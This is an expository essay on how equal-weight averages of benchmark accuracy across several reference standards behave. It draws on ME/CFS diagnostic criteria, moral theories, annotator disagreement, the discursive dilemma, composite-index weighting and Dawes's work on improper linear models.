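# Averaging scores across several reference standards: what equal weights assume and what a single number hides

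## Answer keys, scoring rules and the average taken over them

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing computer systems, today most often language models, the programs behind chatbots. Its makers collect questions, decide which answers count as correct, and publish the share that each system gets right. In many subjects, though, people can defend more than one set of correct answers. For example, two trained annotators may label the same text differently, or two medical bodies may publish different criteria for the same illness. The usual response is to score the system against each set of answers and average the scores with equal weight. The result looks like an ordinary test score but is much harder to interpret.

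### What goes into a score

*BetterBench* (2024), a review of AI benchmarks, uses the now common definition of a benchmark as a combination of a dataset and a metric, adopted by a community of researchers as its shared way of comparing methods. The metric is the formula that turns answers into a number. The dataset is often a list of question-and-answer pairs, which "function as a ground truth" for testing any model, according to *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026).

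A reference standard is the set of answers counted as correct when a system is marked. It is also called an "answer key" or "gold labels". The term is more neutral than "ground truth", which suggests that the answers are simply facts, as they mostly are in school science. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) describes the usual way of producing a reference standard, in which people label items, they disagree, and some rule settles the disagreement. A different rule applied to the same labels can produce a different set of answers.

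Scoring a reply against an answer key also requires a way to decide whether the two match. This is trivial in a multiple-choice test but harder with free text. Evaluators can compare the two as strings of characters, write a rubric with explicit criteria for each level of score, or have a second language model mark the reply, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check such marking against human judgements on a representative sample. A reference standard and its matching rule together make up an evaluation convention.

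Accuracy is then the share of items on which a system's answer matches. The rules of the *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* (2026) give the formula:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{score}_i$$

Here N is the number of questions and score_i is the mark for question i, which in the simplest case is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A system with 83 matches on 100 questions has an accuracy of 83 per cent. Each mark depends on the reply, the key and the matching rule. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) calls accuracy "a joint product" of what the model wrote and what the scoring rule accepted. Accuracy can therefore change when the key or the rule changes, even if every reply stays the same.

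The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to apply the same criteria, rubrics and graders to every model. This makes the comparison between models fair within one convention, but it doesn't help an evaluator choose between two reasonable conventions.

### Why there is more than one key

Two annotators marking the same texts can produce different answer keys. Kulshreshtha and colleagues studied a benchmark for finding personal information in 24,939 customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators had marked nearly every text independently, and their markings were identical on 59.1 per cent of them. When both selected the same stretch of text, they gave it the same type at least 95 per cent of the time in every language. They disagreed mostly about where the information began and ended, such as whether a title is part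 of a person's name or a country code is part of a phone number. If they differ on a title and the scoring rule demands an exact match, a system that leaves the title out is right by one annotator's key and wrong by the other's, even though it found the name.

Professional guidelines can conflict on more consequential matters. Myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) is a long-term illness marked by severe fatigue and post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms after effort. No laboratory test settles the diagnosis. *Current Research Provides Insight into the Biological Basis and Diagnostic Potential* counts over 20 case definitions and notes that, with the biology still largely unknown, no gold standard exists for judging them. Chen (2026), in *ARCagent*, built a question-answering system and a 1,200-query test around ME/CFS because its guidelines contradict one another.

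One of Chen's demonstration queries is whether a patient meets the criteria for myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome if she has had post-exertional malaise, unrefreshing sleep and severe fatigue for five months, but no cognitive impairment. Chen treats cognitive impairment as mandatory under the US Institute of Medicine's 2015 criteria. However, the Institute's report, *Beyond Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (2015), requires either cognitive impairment or orthostatic intolerance, which means symptoms that worsen when the patient is upright. This misreading is an error in the answer key, and correcting it is the only remedy needed.

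Real contradictions are easy enough to find, however. The Institute of Medicine criteria require a substantial loss of function lasting more than six months. NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, allows a diagnosis after three months but makes cognitive difficulties compulsory. Take a patient who has had every symptom on both lists for four months, with no other explanation. She has ME/CFS by the NICE criteria and does not by the American ones. Another patient has been ill for eight months, with orthostatic intolerance and no cognitive difficulties; she has ME/CFS by the American criteria and does not by those of NICE. (Chen's own patient, as it happens, fails both: five months is too short for one, and the absence of cognitive difficulties rules out the other.)

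Answer keys can disagree on many cases. The criteria published in 1994 by the US Centers for Disease Control require six months of fatigue and any four symptoms from a list of eight. The Canadian criteria of 2003, as *Work Rehabilitation and Medical Retirement for Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome Patients* summarises them, require pain, disturbed sleep and two or more neurological or cognitive manifestations, among other things. In *Prevalence of myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) in three regions of England*, 270 patients met the 1994 criteria. Only 127 of them also met the Canadian criteria, so answering "yes" for any of the other 143 is right by the 1994 key and wrong by the Canadian one.

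Moral theories supply a third kind of rival key. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives the standard contrast: utilitarianism judges an act entirely by its outcomes, deontology by its conformity to rules, and virtue ethics by the character of the person who acts. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing one man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. The answer is "permissible" in a utilitarian key and "impermissible" in a deontological key that includes a rule against killing. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models rate the moral acceptability of 42,501 everyday dilemmas under each of five theories, which gave the same items five sets of labels. They present these labels as a consensus among models, not as moral truth.

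Evaluators who mark replies against a moral theory also need to be careful with replies that fit no theory. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found that one model's low rate of utilitarian answers to the trolley problem came from refusals to answer. An evaluator who counted every non-utilitarian reply as deontological would have misclassified those refusals.

Finally, the answer key may be the same but the matching rule different. In Pall's example, the reference answer to a dividend question is "Rs. 19,000 crore" (a crore is ten million). A model that replies "19,000 crore" has done the sum correctly but scores zero under string matching. The rules of the *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* combine a strict and a lenient test into one score. A number and its unit should match exactly, but a reply that fails this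 test then gets a looser comparison based on text similarity. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a benchmark of questions on the EU's AI Act, keeps strict and loose scores separate. Its loose score counts how many of the expected Articles and Annexes an answer cites, ignoring subdivisions, so citing the right Article but the wrong paragraph can still earn credit.

These standards are defensible in different senses. Where a name begins and ends is a convention, and either version would work if everyone followed it. Rival moral theories are competing answers to the same question, and someone who accepts one generally thinks the others are wrong. Strict and lenient matching measure different things. As Pall points out, strict scoring is the right choice for someone whose software will reject a badly formatted reply. An argument for averaging that works for annotators' conventions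 may therefore fail for moral theories.

### Averaging over standards and averaging over tasks

If a system's accuracies under k reference standards are a₁ to aₖ, their equal-weight average is (a₁ + … + aₖ)/k. Evaluators also use this formula to combine scores on different sets of questions, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

Chen's test of ME/CFS queries provides the scores needed for both kinds of average. It has eight categories of question, including diagnosis, the history of guideline revisions, and requests that a system ought to decline. Chen reports an overall score of 90.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is the plain mean of its eight category scores. These range from 73.8 on the requests to decline to 94.3 on revision history. This is an average over tasks, because each category score comes from different items. When Chen marked the answers by keyword search instead of with a judge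 model, GPT-5.5 scored 77.3. Averaging 90.2 and 77.3, which Chen does not do, would be averaging over evaluation conventions, because the items are the same and only the marking differs.

Weights matter in an average over tasks too. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, consider a test for a condition that 1 per cent of cases have, and a rule that always answers "no". The rule's accuracy is 0.990, since accuracy weights the positive and negative cases by their number. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the success rates on the two groups, is 0.500. A system that labels every case correctly scores 1 on both measures. Success on the positive cases doesn't logically exclude success on the negative ones, though achieving both may be hard in practice.

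When scores are averaged over several standards, a single reply may not be able to satisfy all of them. If two standards give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, for example, no reply can earn the mark under both. A test item is contested if at least two of the standards give different answers to it. Only an average over standards can contain this kind of contradiction, but not every such average does. If a lenient rule passes everything that a strict rule passes, a reply in exactly the expected form satisfies both.

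Evaluators can sometimes remove the contradiction before marking begins, for example by changing the question. When a query asks what the guidelines say about exercise therapy, the correct answer may be that they conflict, and Chen expects replies to such queries to present both positions. This does not help a doctor who has to decide whether a patient has the illness.

Another way is to merge the keys before marking. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, took the majority vote of five participants as the human choice on each dilemma. A merger can also be less deliberate. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that when the two annotators of the personal-information benchmark disagreed and there was no third reading, the production process kept the first annotator's version 98.7 per cent of the time. Merging leaves one key and one accuracy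 score, which doesn't reflect the disagreement. Averaging marks the answers against each key separately and combines only the results.

### Three systems with the same average

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and two reference standards, P and Q, which give the same answer to 80 questions and opposite answers to the other 20. The questions could be short descriptions of patients, with P as the American criteria for ME/CFS and Q as the NICE criteria.

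Three systems take the test, and all answer the 80 uncontested questions correctly. On the 20 contested questions, System A gives P's answers, System B gives Q's, and System C gives P's on 10 and Q's on the other 10.

| System | Accuracy under P | Accuracy under Q | Equal-weight average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 90 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

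All three average 90, because any answer to a contested question earns a mark under exactly one of the two standards. But a clinic that uses the NICE criteria would find B right about every patient and A wrong about one in five.

A system's score profile lists its score under each named standard. A's profile, for example, is 100 under P and 80 under Q. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest of these scores. It distinguishes C from the other two systems, but only the profile distinguishes A from B. C diagnosed half of the contested patients by one set of criteria and half by the other, and the scores don't show why, so its range of 0 doesn't mean that it applied a coherent compromise.

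An evaluator can respond to a case like this in four main ways. She can keep the equal-weight average, arguing that it is simple and favours neither standard. She can choose the weights openly, for example by counting Q more heavily than P in a test meant for English clinics. She can change the combining rule, for example by taking each system's lowest score, which would put C first with 90 against 80 for the others. Or she can report each system's scores separately, naming the standard for each.

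## What an equal-weight average rewards where the standards disagree

Systems A, B and C earned half a mark in the average for every answer they gave to a contested question. This result extends to any number of standards and shows what a system has to do to get a high average.

### An answer earns the share of standards that endorse it

Suppose a test has N questions and K reference standards, each of which gives an answer to every question. Let xᵢ be the system's answer to question i, and let yᵢₖ be the answer that standard k counts as correct. Averaging the system's accuracies over the K standards gives

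$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_i=y_{ik}]\right)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[x_i=y_{ik}]\right)$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Both sides contain the same marks. The left side adds them up standard by standard, the right side question by question. The large bracket on the right is the share of standards that endorse the system's answer to question i. An answer that two standards out of three accept therefore earns two-thirds of a mark. If the evaluator uses unequal weights that sum to 1, the answer earns the combined weight of the standards behind it. The weights work as votes, and the equal-weight average gives each standard one vote.

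Researchers who collect labels from several people often calculate these vote shares directly. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) defines a "soft target" for each text and emotion as the share of annotators who chose that emotion. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection on TikTok, scores classifiers against similar labels. If q is the support for the positive label on an item, a classifier adds q to its count of correct answers by giving that label, or 1 − q by withholding it. The study estimates q with statistical models of the three to six votes on each item, so its results are close but not identical to an average over annotators.

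The identity holds only if every standard covers every question. If one annotator labels 100 texts and another labels only 50 of them, averaging the two accuracies gives each of the second annotator's labels twice the influence of each of the first's. The score must also be a plain sum over questions, as accuracy is. F1 isn't such a sum. It combines the share of a classifier's flags that are right with the share of true cases it flags, and averaging it over annotators can give a different result from calculating it once from the vote shares.

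Partial credit of this kind may not match how useful an answer is to anyone. The reply "19,000 crore" in Pall's example earns half a mark when averaged over a strict and a lenient matching rule, though it is fully correct to a human reader and useless to software that needs the exact format. Equal weighting also gives a mistake in a key the same effect on the score as a difference of opinion. If one of two keys contains Chen's misreading of the American ME/CFS criteria, a system that repeats the misreading gets half a mark.

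### What the average of two standards leaves out

With two standards, P and Q, the average has a simple form. Let d be the share of questions that are contested, e the share of all questions that are uncontested and answered wrongly, and f the share that are contested and answered as neither standard does. Uncontested questions with right answers make up 1 − d − e of the test and earn full marks. Contested questions on which the system sides with P or Q make up d − f and earn half marks. Assuming that no reply can satisfy both standards on a contested question,

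$$\text{average} = (1-d-e)+\frac{d-f}{2} = 1-\frac{d}{2}-e-\frac{f}{2}$$

No system can average more than 1 − d/2. In the example with A, B and C, d is 0.2 and the ceiling is 90 per cent, so all three have the highest average possible. A reader who infers ten mistakes from a score of 90 is wrong about all three systems. The ceiling can be much lower. It would be 73.5 per cent on a test made up of the 270 English patients who met the 1994 criteria for ME/CFS, because only 127 of them also met the Canadian criteria.

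The formula does not show whose answers the system gave on the contested questions. Let p be the share of all questions that are contested and on which the system gives P's answer, and q the share on which it gives Q's. Its accuracy is 1 − d − e + p under P and 1 − d − e + q under Q, so the difference between the two scores is p − q. This difference is 20 points for A, −20 for B and 0 for C. Readers can work out both scores from the average and the difference, but not if an evaluator publishes only the average.

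If every question is yes-or-no and the system always answers, f is zero and the average is 1 − d/2 − e. Since d is the same for every system, only e affects their ranking. The evaluator would get the same ranking by deleting the contested questions and counting mistakes on the rest. She might be content with that if she has no view on which standard is right on the contested questions, but "accuracy on the questions where P and Q agree" would then be a clearer name for what she has measured. On that scale, A, B and C would each score 100.

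A system that declines to answer ten of the 20 contested questions loses five points, the same as a system that gets five uncontested questions wrong. Yet those five errors are wrong diagnoses, while telling a doctor that the criteria conflict on a patient may be the most useful reply available.

### Adding a third standard

An equal-weight average is neutral between P and Q only if they deserve equal weight. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining statistics into country indices, calls weights "essentially value judgements" and points out that equal weighting is still a weighting. One common defence of equal weights is the principle of indifference, roughly the idea that someone with no reason to favour either side should treat them alike. To apply it, the evaluator still has to decide what counts as a side.

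Suppose she adds a third standard, R, which agrees with P and Q on the 80 uncontested questions. On the 20 contested ones, R agrees with P on 18 and with Q on two. On those 18 questions, P's answer now earns two-thirds of a mark and Q's earns one-third.

| System | Under P | Under Q | Under R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 98 | 92.7 |
| B | 80 | 100 | 82 | 87.3 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 88 to 92 | 89.3 to 90.7 |

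C's score under R depends on how it answered the two questions where R agrees with Q. A now leads B by more than five points, although neither system's answers have changed. A system gets the best possible average, 93.3, by giving R's answers throughout.

Whether A deserves its lead depends on where R came from. If a third medical body examined the evidence for itself and mostly agreed with P, its agreement is a reason to take P more seriously. If R is a light revision of P, the evaluator has counted one opinion twice. With only two standards to begin with, one repetition is enough to make that opinion the view of the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes the general property of majority methods for combining sources, which is that any view will become the group's view if it is repeated enough times.

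Researchers have measured the same effect of near-duplicates in averages over tasks. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, compared 51 models on 12 tests of abilities that robots need, such as spatial reasoning. Two pairs of tests ranked the models very similarly, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. One pair tested pointing, which means locating an object or a free space in an image. When the researchers replaced each pair with its mean, so that it counted once instead of twice, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight places and GPT-4o rose nine. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't claim the new ranking is the correct one, because merging the pairs is also a choice.

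Exact copies are easy to correct for by splitting one standard's weight among them. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that adding a second set of measurements of 13 benchmarks to a collection that already included them raised their share of the total weight from 33.8 to 44.1 per cent. Dividing each benchmark's weight among its measurements kept the share constant. But this requires knowing that two entries are the same thing, which is often unclear for reference standards. P and R give the same answer to 98 of the 100 questions, but two independent and excellent panels of doctors would too, so this agreement doesn't show whether P and R are copies.

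Correlation alone can't settle whether two standards are redundant. The OECD handbook gives the example of two measures of how ready firms are for online business: the percentage that use the internet and the percentage that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88 in 2003, but the handbook leaves open whether they should get less weight or whether they measure different things. It recommends considering what the indicators mean as well as the statistics. For reference standards, that means finding out who wrote each one, what evidence they used, and whether they could see the other standard while writing.

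### The best answers one by one may not fit together

The average is a sum over questions, so a system maximises it by choosing, for each question separately, the answer that matches the most standards. Together, those answers may not fit any coherent standard.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, use a court case from the legal literature to explain the problem. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

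| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Most endorsed answer | yes | yes | no |

Each judge has applied the law correctly to his or her own findings. But the majority answers are inconsistent with the law, because a majority affirms each of the two conditions for liability and a majority denies liability. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

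The three judges' rulings can serve as three answer keys for a three-question test. A system that answers "yes, yes, no" matches each judge on two questions out of three, so it averages 66.7 per cent. A system that copies any one judge scores 100 per cent against that judge and 33.3 against each of the others, which averages 55.6. The only other answers consistent with the law, "no, no, no", average 44.4. The system with the highest average is therefore the one that breaks the rule all three judges accept.

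The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the same case using distance, the number of answers on which a candidate verdict differs from a judge's. The incoherent verdict has a total distance of 3, each judge's own verdict has 4, and "no, no, no" has 5. Subtracting each total from nine, the number of answers the judges gave, and dividing by nine gives the averages above.

Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit prove that no method of combining judgments can guarantee a complete and logically consistent result if it also works for any combination of individually rational views, ignores who holds which view, and treats every question in the same way, using only the views on that question. Taking the most endorsed answer to each question, with equal votes, meets all three conditions, so it cannot guarantee consistent answers.

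She can give up one of the conditions. She could mark only the questions about the contract and the breach, and let the answer on liability follow from them. Or she could consider only consistent sets of answers and look for the one with the highest average. In the court case, this second method produces a three-way tie between the judges.

Some collections of standards never cause the problem. Suppose an odd number of people can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. List and Pettit report a theorem that the majority answers are then those of the person in the middle. The standards P, R and Q form such a line, which is why the best strategy in that example was to copy R. Three definitions of an illness also form one if each includes every patient that the stricter ones include.

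The problem also arises only when the questions are logically connected. If each question is about a different patient, the majority answers can't contradict one another, though they may still follow no definition that a doctor could write down. They can contradict one another, as in the court case, when a test asks separately whether the same patient has been ill for long enough, whether her symptoms are of the required kind, and whether she has ME/CFS. The difficulty goes further with moral theories, because part of a theory's appeal is that it justifies its verdicts on different cases in the same way. A system that takes the majority side on each dilemma may have no such common justification.

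### How the number of criteria sets the weight of a theory

So far each standard has had equal weight. In practice a standard may consist of several criteria, and a plain average then gives equal weight to each criterion instead of each standard.

Choi and colleagues asked people and language models to resolve moral dilemmas by reframing them, for example by bringing in a person or principle that the original options ignored. Philosophy specialists rated the proposals with checklists for three moral theories. The deontological checklist has five questions on matters such as honesty and human rights, the utilitarian checklist has four, all about kinds of benefit, and the virtue ethics checklist has five. Two raters answered each question with "yes" (1), "a bit" (0.5) or "no" (0), and the researchers converted the mean ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

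| | Criteria | Share of weight | GPT-5 | Qwen 3.5 122B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 5 | 35.7% | 92.56 | 88.50 | 89.50 | 76.88 |
| Utilitarianism | 4 | 28.6% | 85.00 | 80.86 | 77.11 | 73.75 |
| Virtue ethics | 5 | 35.7% | 89.13 | 83.19 | 81.38 | 72.69 |
| Overall, as published | 14 | | 89.17 | 84.42 | 83.06 | 74.49 |
| Overall, equal weight per theory | | | 88.90 | 84.18 | 82.66 | 74.44 |

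The published overall score is the mean of the 14 criteria. Four of these belong to utilitarianism and five to each of the other theories, so utilitarianism gets less weight. Weighting the theories equally lowers GPT-5's score from 89.17 to 88.90, because its utilitarian ratings are its lowest.

The effect here is tiny, and the order of the four sources stays the same. Claude does better than Qwen by the deontological criteria and worse by the other two sets, but deontology would need nearly three-quarters of the weight to put Claude ahead. Still, the weights came from the number of questions on each list, so writing the lists differently would have changed them. The question on human rights, for instance, mentions freedom, safety and equal treatment. If the specialists had split it into three questions, deontology would have had seven of the 16 criteria, or 44 per cent of the weight, with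 no change in anyone's view of its merits. Evaluators who want to weight theories by how likely they think each is to be true, another option in the philosophical literature, would have to set those weights deliberately.

Outside ethics, too, a group with more criteria gets more weight in an equal-weight average. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use software tools for financial tasks, averages nine metrics. A language model judges six of them, so its judgements carry two-thirds of the weight. Giving the judged and calculated groups half the weight each barely changed the ranking of 13 models. A larger group's extra weight changes the ranking only if the groups rank the systems differently.

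The scores in the moral study are ratings, not accuracies. A single proposal can satisfy all 14 criteria, so disagreement between the theories does not impose the ceiling of 1 − d/2. Choi and colleagues also warn against comparing the theories, because each has a different checklist. GPT-5 may have scored higher for deontology (92.56) than for utilitarianism (85.00) only because the utilitarian questions were harder to satisfy.

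The four sources' scores also differ least under utilitarianism, where the best and worst are 11 points apart, compared with about 16 under each of the other theories. This gives utilitarianism less influence on the ranking, however many votes it has.

### Equal weights can produce unequal influence

The weight in the formula is the nominal weight. The effective weight is how much a score in fact influences the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, study the gap between the two in indices that rank countries and universities. They measure influence with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

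$$S_i=\frac{V\big(E(y\mid x_i)\big)}{V(y)}$$

Here y is the index, xᵢ is one of its components, E(y | xᵢ) is the average value of y among cases with a given value of that component, and V is the variance, a measure of how widely values are spread. The ratio is the share of the variance in the index that would disappear, on average, if the component were the same in every case. When the relationship between the component and the index is linear, the ratio equals their squared correlation.

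The paper's first illustration is a dean who rates professors by giving equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variance in the overall score, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the smaller figure, but its formula gives 1/9.) Who ranks first therefore depends mostly on publications, because that is where the professors differ most.

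Even if the dean rescales the three scores to have the same variance, equal weights may not give them equal influence. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, their correlation ratios are 0.66 each and that of publications is 0.23, so teaching has almost three times the influence of publications. This happens because scores that move together reinforce each other, as near-duplicate standards do to a greater degree.

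Paruolo and colleagues found large gaps in well-known indices. The table shows two components from each of five.

| Index | Component | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index 2009 | Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| | Enrolment in education | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Human Development Index 2010 | Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| | Income | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking 2008 | Teacher–student ratio | 0.20 | 0.21 |
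| | Citations per faculty member | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Index of African Governance 2008 | Rule of law | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| | Human development | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| | Sustainable world | 0.29 | 0.06 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, life expectancy has three times the nominal weight of enrolment but no more influence. The components are so strongly correlated that the weights are "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some components are negatively correlated, and two components with the same nominal weight differ tenfold in influence. Equal weights do work as intended in the 2010 Human Development Index.

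Choosing better weights may not help. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which nominal weights would give each component its declared importance. For four of the five indices they tested in this way, the solution included negative weights, which would penalise a country or university for doing well on those components.

AI benchmarks have similar features. Across the 12 tests that Navasardyan and Davtyan examined, the standard deviation of the models' scores ranged from 6 to 20 points. The two pointing tests had the largest spreads and correlated highly with each other, and both features give pointing extra weight in a plain average. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the six scores on a popular leaderboard for open language models carry only about 1.7 independent signals.

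The same can happen with two reference standards. For example, four new systems could take the earlier test of 100 yes-or-no questions, where P and Q disagree on 20.

| System | Uncontested mistakes | Under P | Under Q | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 97 | 83 | 90 |
| X | 6 | 89 | 79 | 84 |
| Y | 7 | 81 | 85 | 83 |
| Z | 13 | 73 | 81 | 77 |

The average ranks the four systems exactly as P does, including the three pairs whose order differs between P and Q (W and Y, X and Y, X and Z). X comes second overall despite having the lowest score under Q. The scores have a variance of 80 under P and 5 under Q, and the two sets of scores are uncorrelated across these systems. The squared correlation with the average is therefore 0.94 for P and 0.06 for Q.

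This is consistent with the vote-share identity. The nominal weights are equal, so a match with P and a match with Q each still earn half a mark, and a point gained under one standard offsets a point lost under the other. But the ranking depends on how much the systems' scores differ under each standard, and under Q they differ little. With a different group of systems, the ranking might depend mainly on Q.

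An evaluator who wants P and Q to have equal influence can divide each set of scores by its standard deviation before averaging. Y then overtakes X. But because the standard deviation is four times as large under P as under Q, a match with Q now adds four times as much to the average as a match with P, and Q has 80 per cent of the weight on the contested questions. Unless the standard deviations are equal, she has to choose between counting matches equally and giving the two standards equal influence.

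Rescaling also magnifies chance differences. With 100 questions, an accuracy of around 80 per cent has a standard error of about four points, which is more than the standard deviation of the four scores under Q. Much of the difference between the systems under Q could therefore be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The rescaled weights also depend on which systems are tested. If a fifth system scored very low under Q, the spread under Q would grow, each match with Q would count for less, and X could move back ahead of Y even if neither changed an answer.

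## The case for one equal-weight average

A plain average of unrescaled accuracies doesn't depend on which other systems took the test. It also leaves the analyst little discretion and treats the standards alike when nobody can justify ranking them. A better set of weights would often give nearly the same ranking of systems.

### A rule fixed before the scores are known

Systems A and B tied at 90 when standards P and Q counted equally. If P has weight w instead, A scores 80 + 20w and B scores 100 − 20w, so A wins when w is above one-half and B wins when it is below. An analyst who sets the weight after seeing the scores can therefore choose the winner, and she could defend either choice because both standards are reputable. A rule requiring equal weights prevents this.

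The psychologist Robyn Dawes gives a practical example of the same concern in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In 1970 he suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a points system to decide which departments would lose fellowships. He was told that human judgement can't be systematised. Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had realised that it could not ethically or politically make the cuts by intuition.

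A fixed formula also keeps old results comparable with new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of general ability for AI models, estimates the difficulty of its benchmarks from all the available scores together. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, warns that a model's value may shift slightly when results for other models are added. A model's equal-weight average doesn't change when other models are scored, as long as the questions and standards stay the same. Adding a standard does change it, as when adding R raised A from 90 to 92.7.

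These are good reasons to fix the weights in advance, but they don't show that the weights should be equal. A 60/40 split, announced in advance and kept for ten years, would limit discretion and preserve comparisons just as well. The argument for equal weights is that an evaluator who gives P 60 per cent has to explain why to the supporters of Q. If she has no explanation, equal weights are the easiest to defend to both sides.

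Dawes describes a dispute that was settled with equal weights. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do. The policymakers said it should stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each of these three considerations. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. The top-scoring bullet stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

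Equal weights were only partly responsible for this success. The new bullet was better than the old one on every consideration, so people with very different priorities could all prefer it. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have picked one of those eight. The choice among the eight did depend on the weights, and equal weights were less neutral than they sound. The experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting them separately gave the avoidance of harm about two-thirds of the weight. Combining them into one consideration would have given it half.

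### How well equal weights predict

When statisticians know the outcome that several scores are supposed to predict, they can use regression to find the weights that predict it best. Dawes collected five comparisons of these fitted weights with equal weights. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the actual outcomes. The column for new data is the fairest test of fitted weights because those cases were not used to fit them.

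| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new data | Fitted weights, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients, from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, from 10 variables (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades of the same students (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
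| Later faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students, from 3 variables | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every comparison, and better than fitted weights on new data in three of the four comparisons available. Two of those three use the same 90 students, so two data sets favor equal weights and one favors fitted weights. Fitted weights did better in the largest study, which had about 78 patients for each predictor. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 observations per predictor before they outperform equal weights, while the Illinois study had only nine.

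This is encouraging for anyone who has scores for only a dozen systems and can't fit weights reliably. But Dawes's studies had an outcome to predict, such as a grade or a diagnosis. An evaluator choosing between two definitions of an illness usually has no such outcome, and if she did, she could use it as the answer key. Dawes also discusses predictions whose outcome can't be measured, such as an applicant's later professional success. Admissions officers can still add up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, because they know that better results on each make success more likely. An evaluator can't treat two answer keys this way when they disagree about a patient, at least for that patient, because they support different answers.

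In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to explain the success of equal weights with a theorem. Suppose that k uncorrelated, standardised predictors have true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing every weight with 0.5 should then lose, on average, less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome. The proof uses the fact that the loss from each predictor is the square of the error in its weight.

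The figure is half what it should be. If a weight is spread evenly within 0.25 of its replacement, its average squared error is 0.25²/3, or 1/48, so the expected loss for k predictors is k/48. For three predictors that is about 6 per cent of the variance instead of 3. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, mentions an earlier published correction and objects, more seriously, that the theorem's assumptions can't hold for more than three predictors, because four uncorrelated predictors with weights like these would explain more than 100 per cent of the variance.

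Rozeboom still accepts that equal weights are often nearly as good as the best ones, though more because the scores correlate strongly than because of Wainer's theorem.

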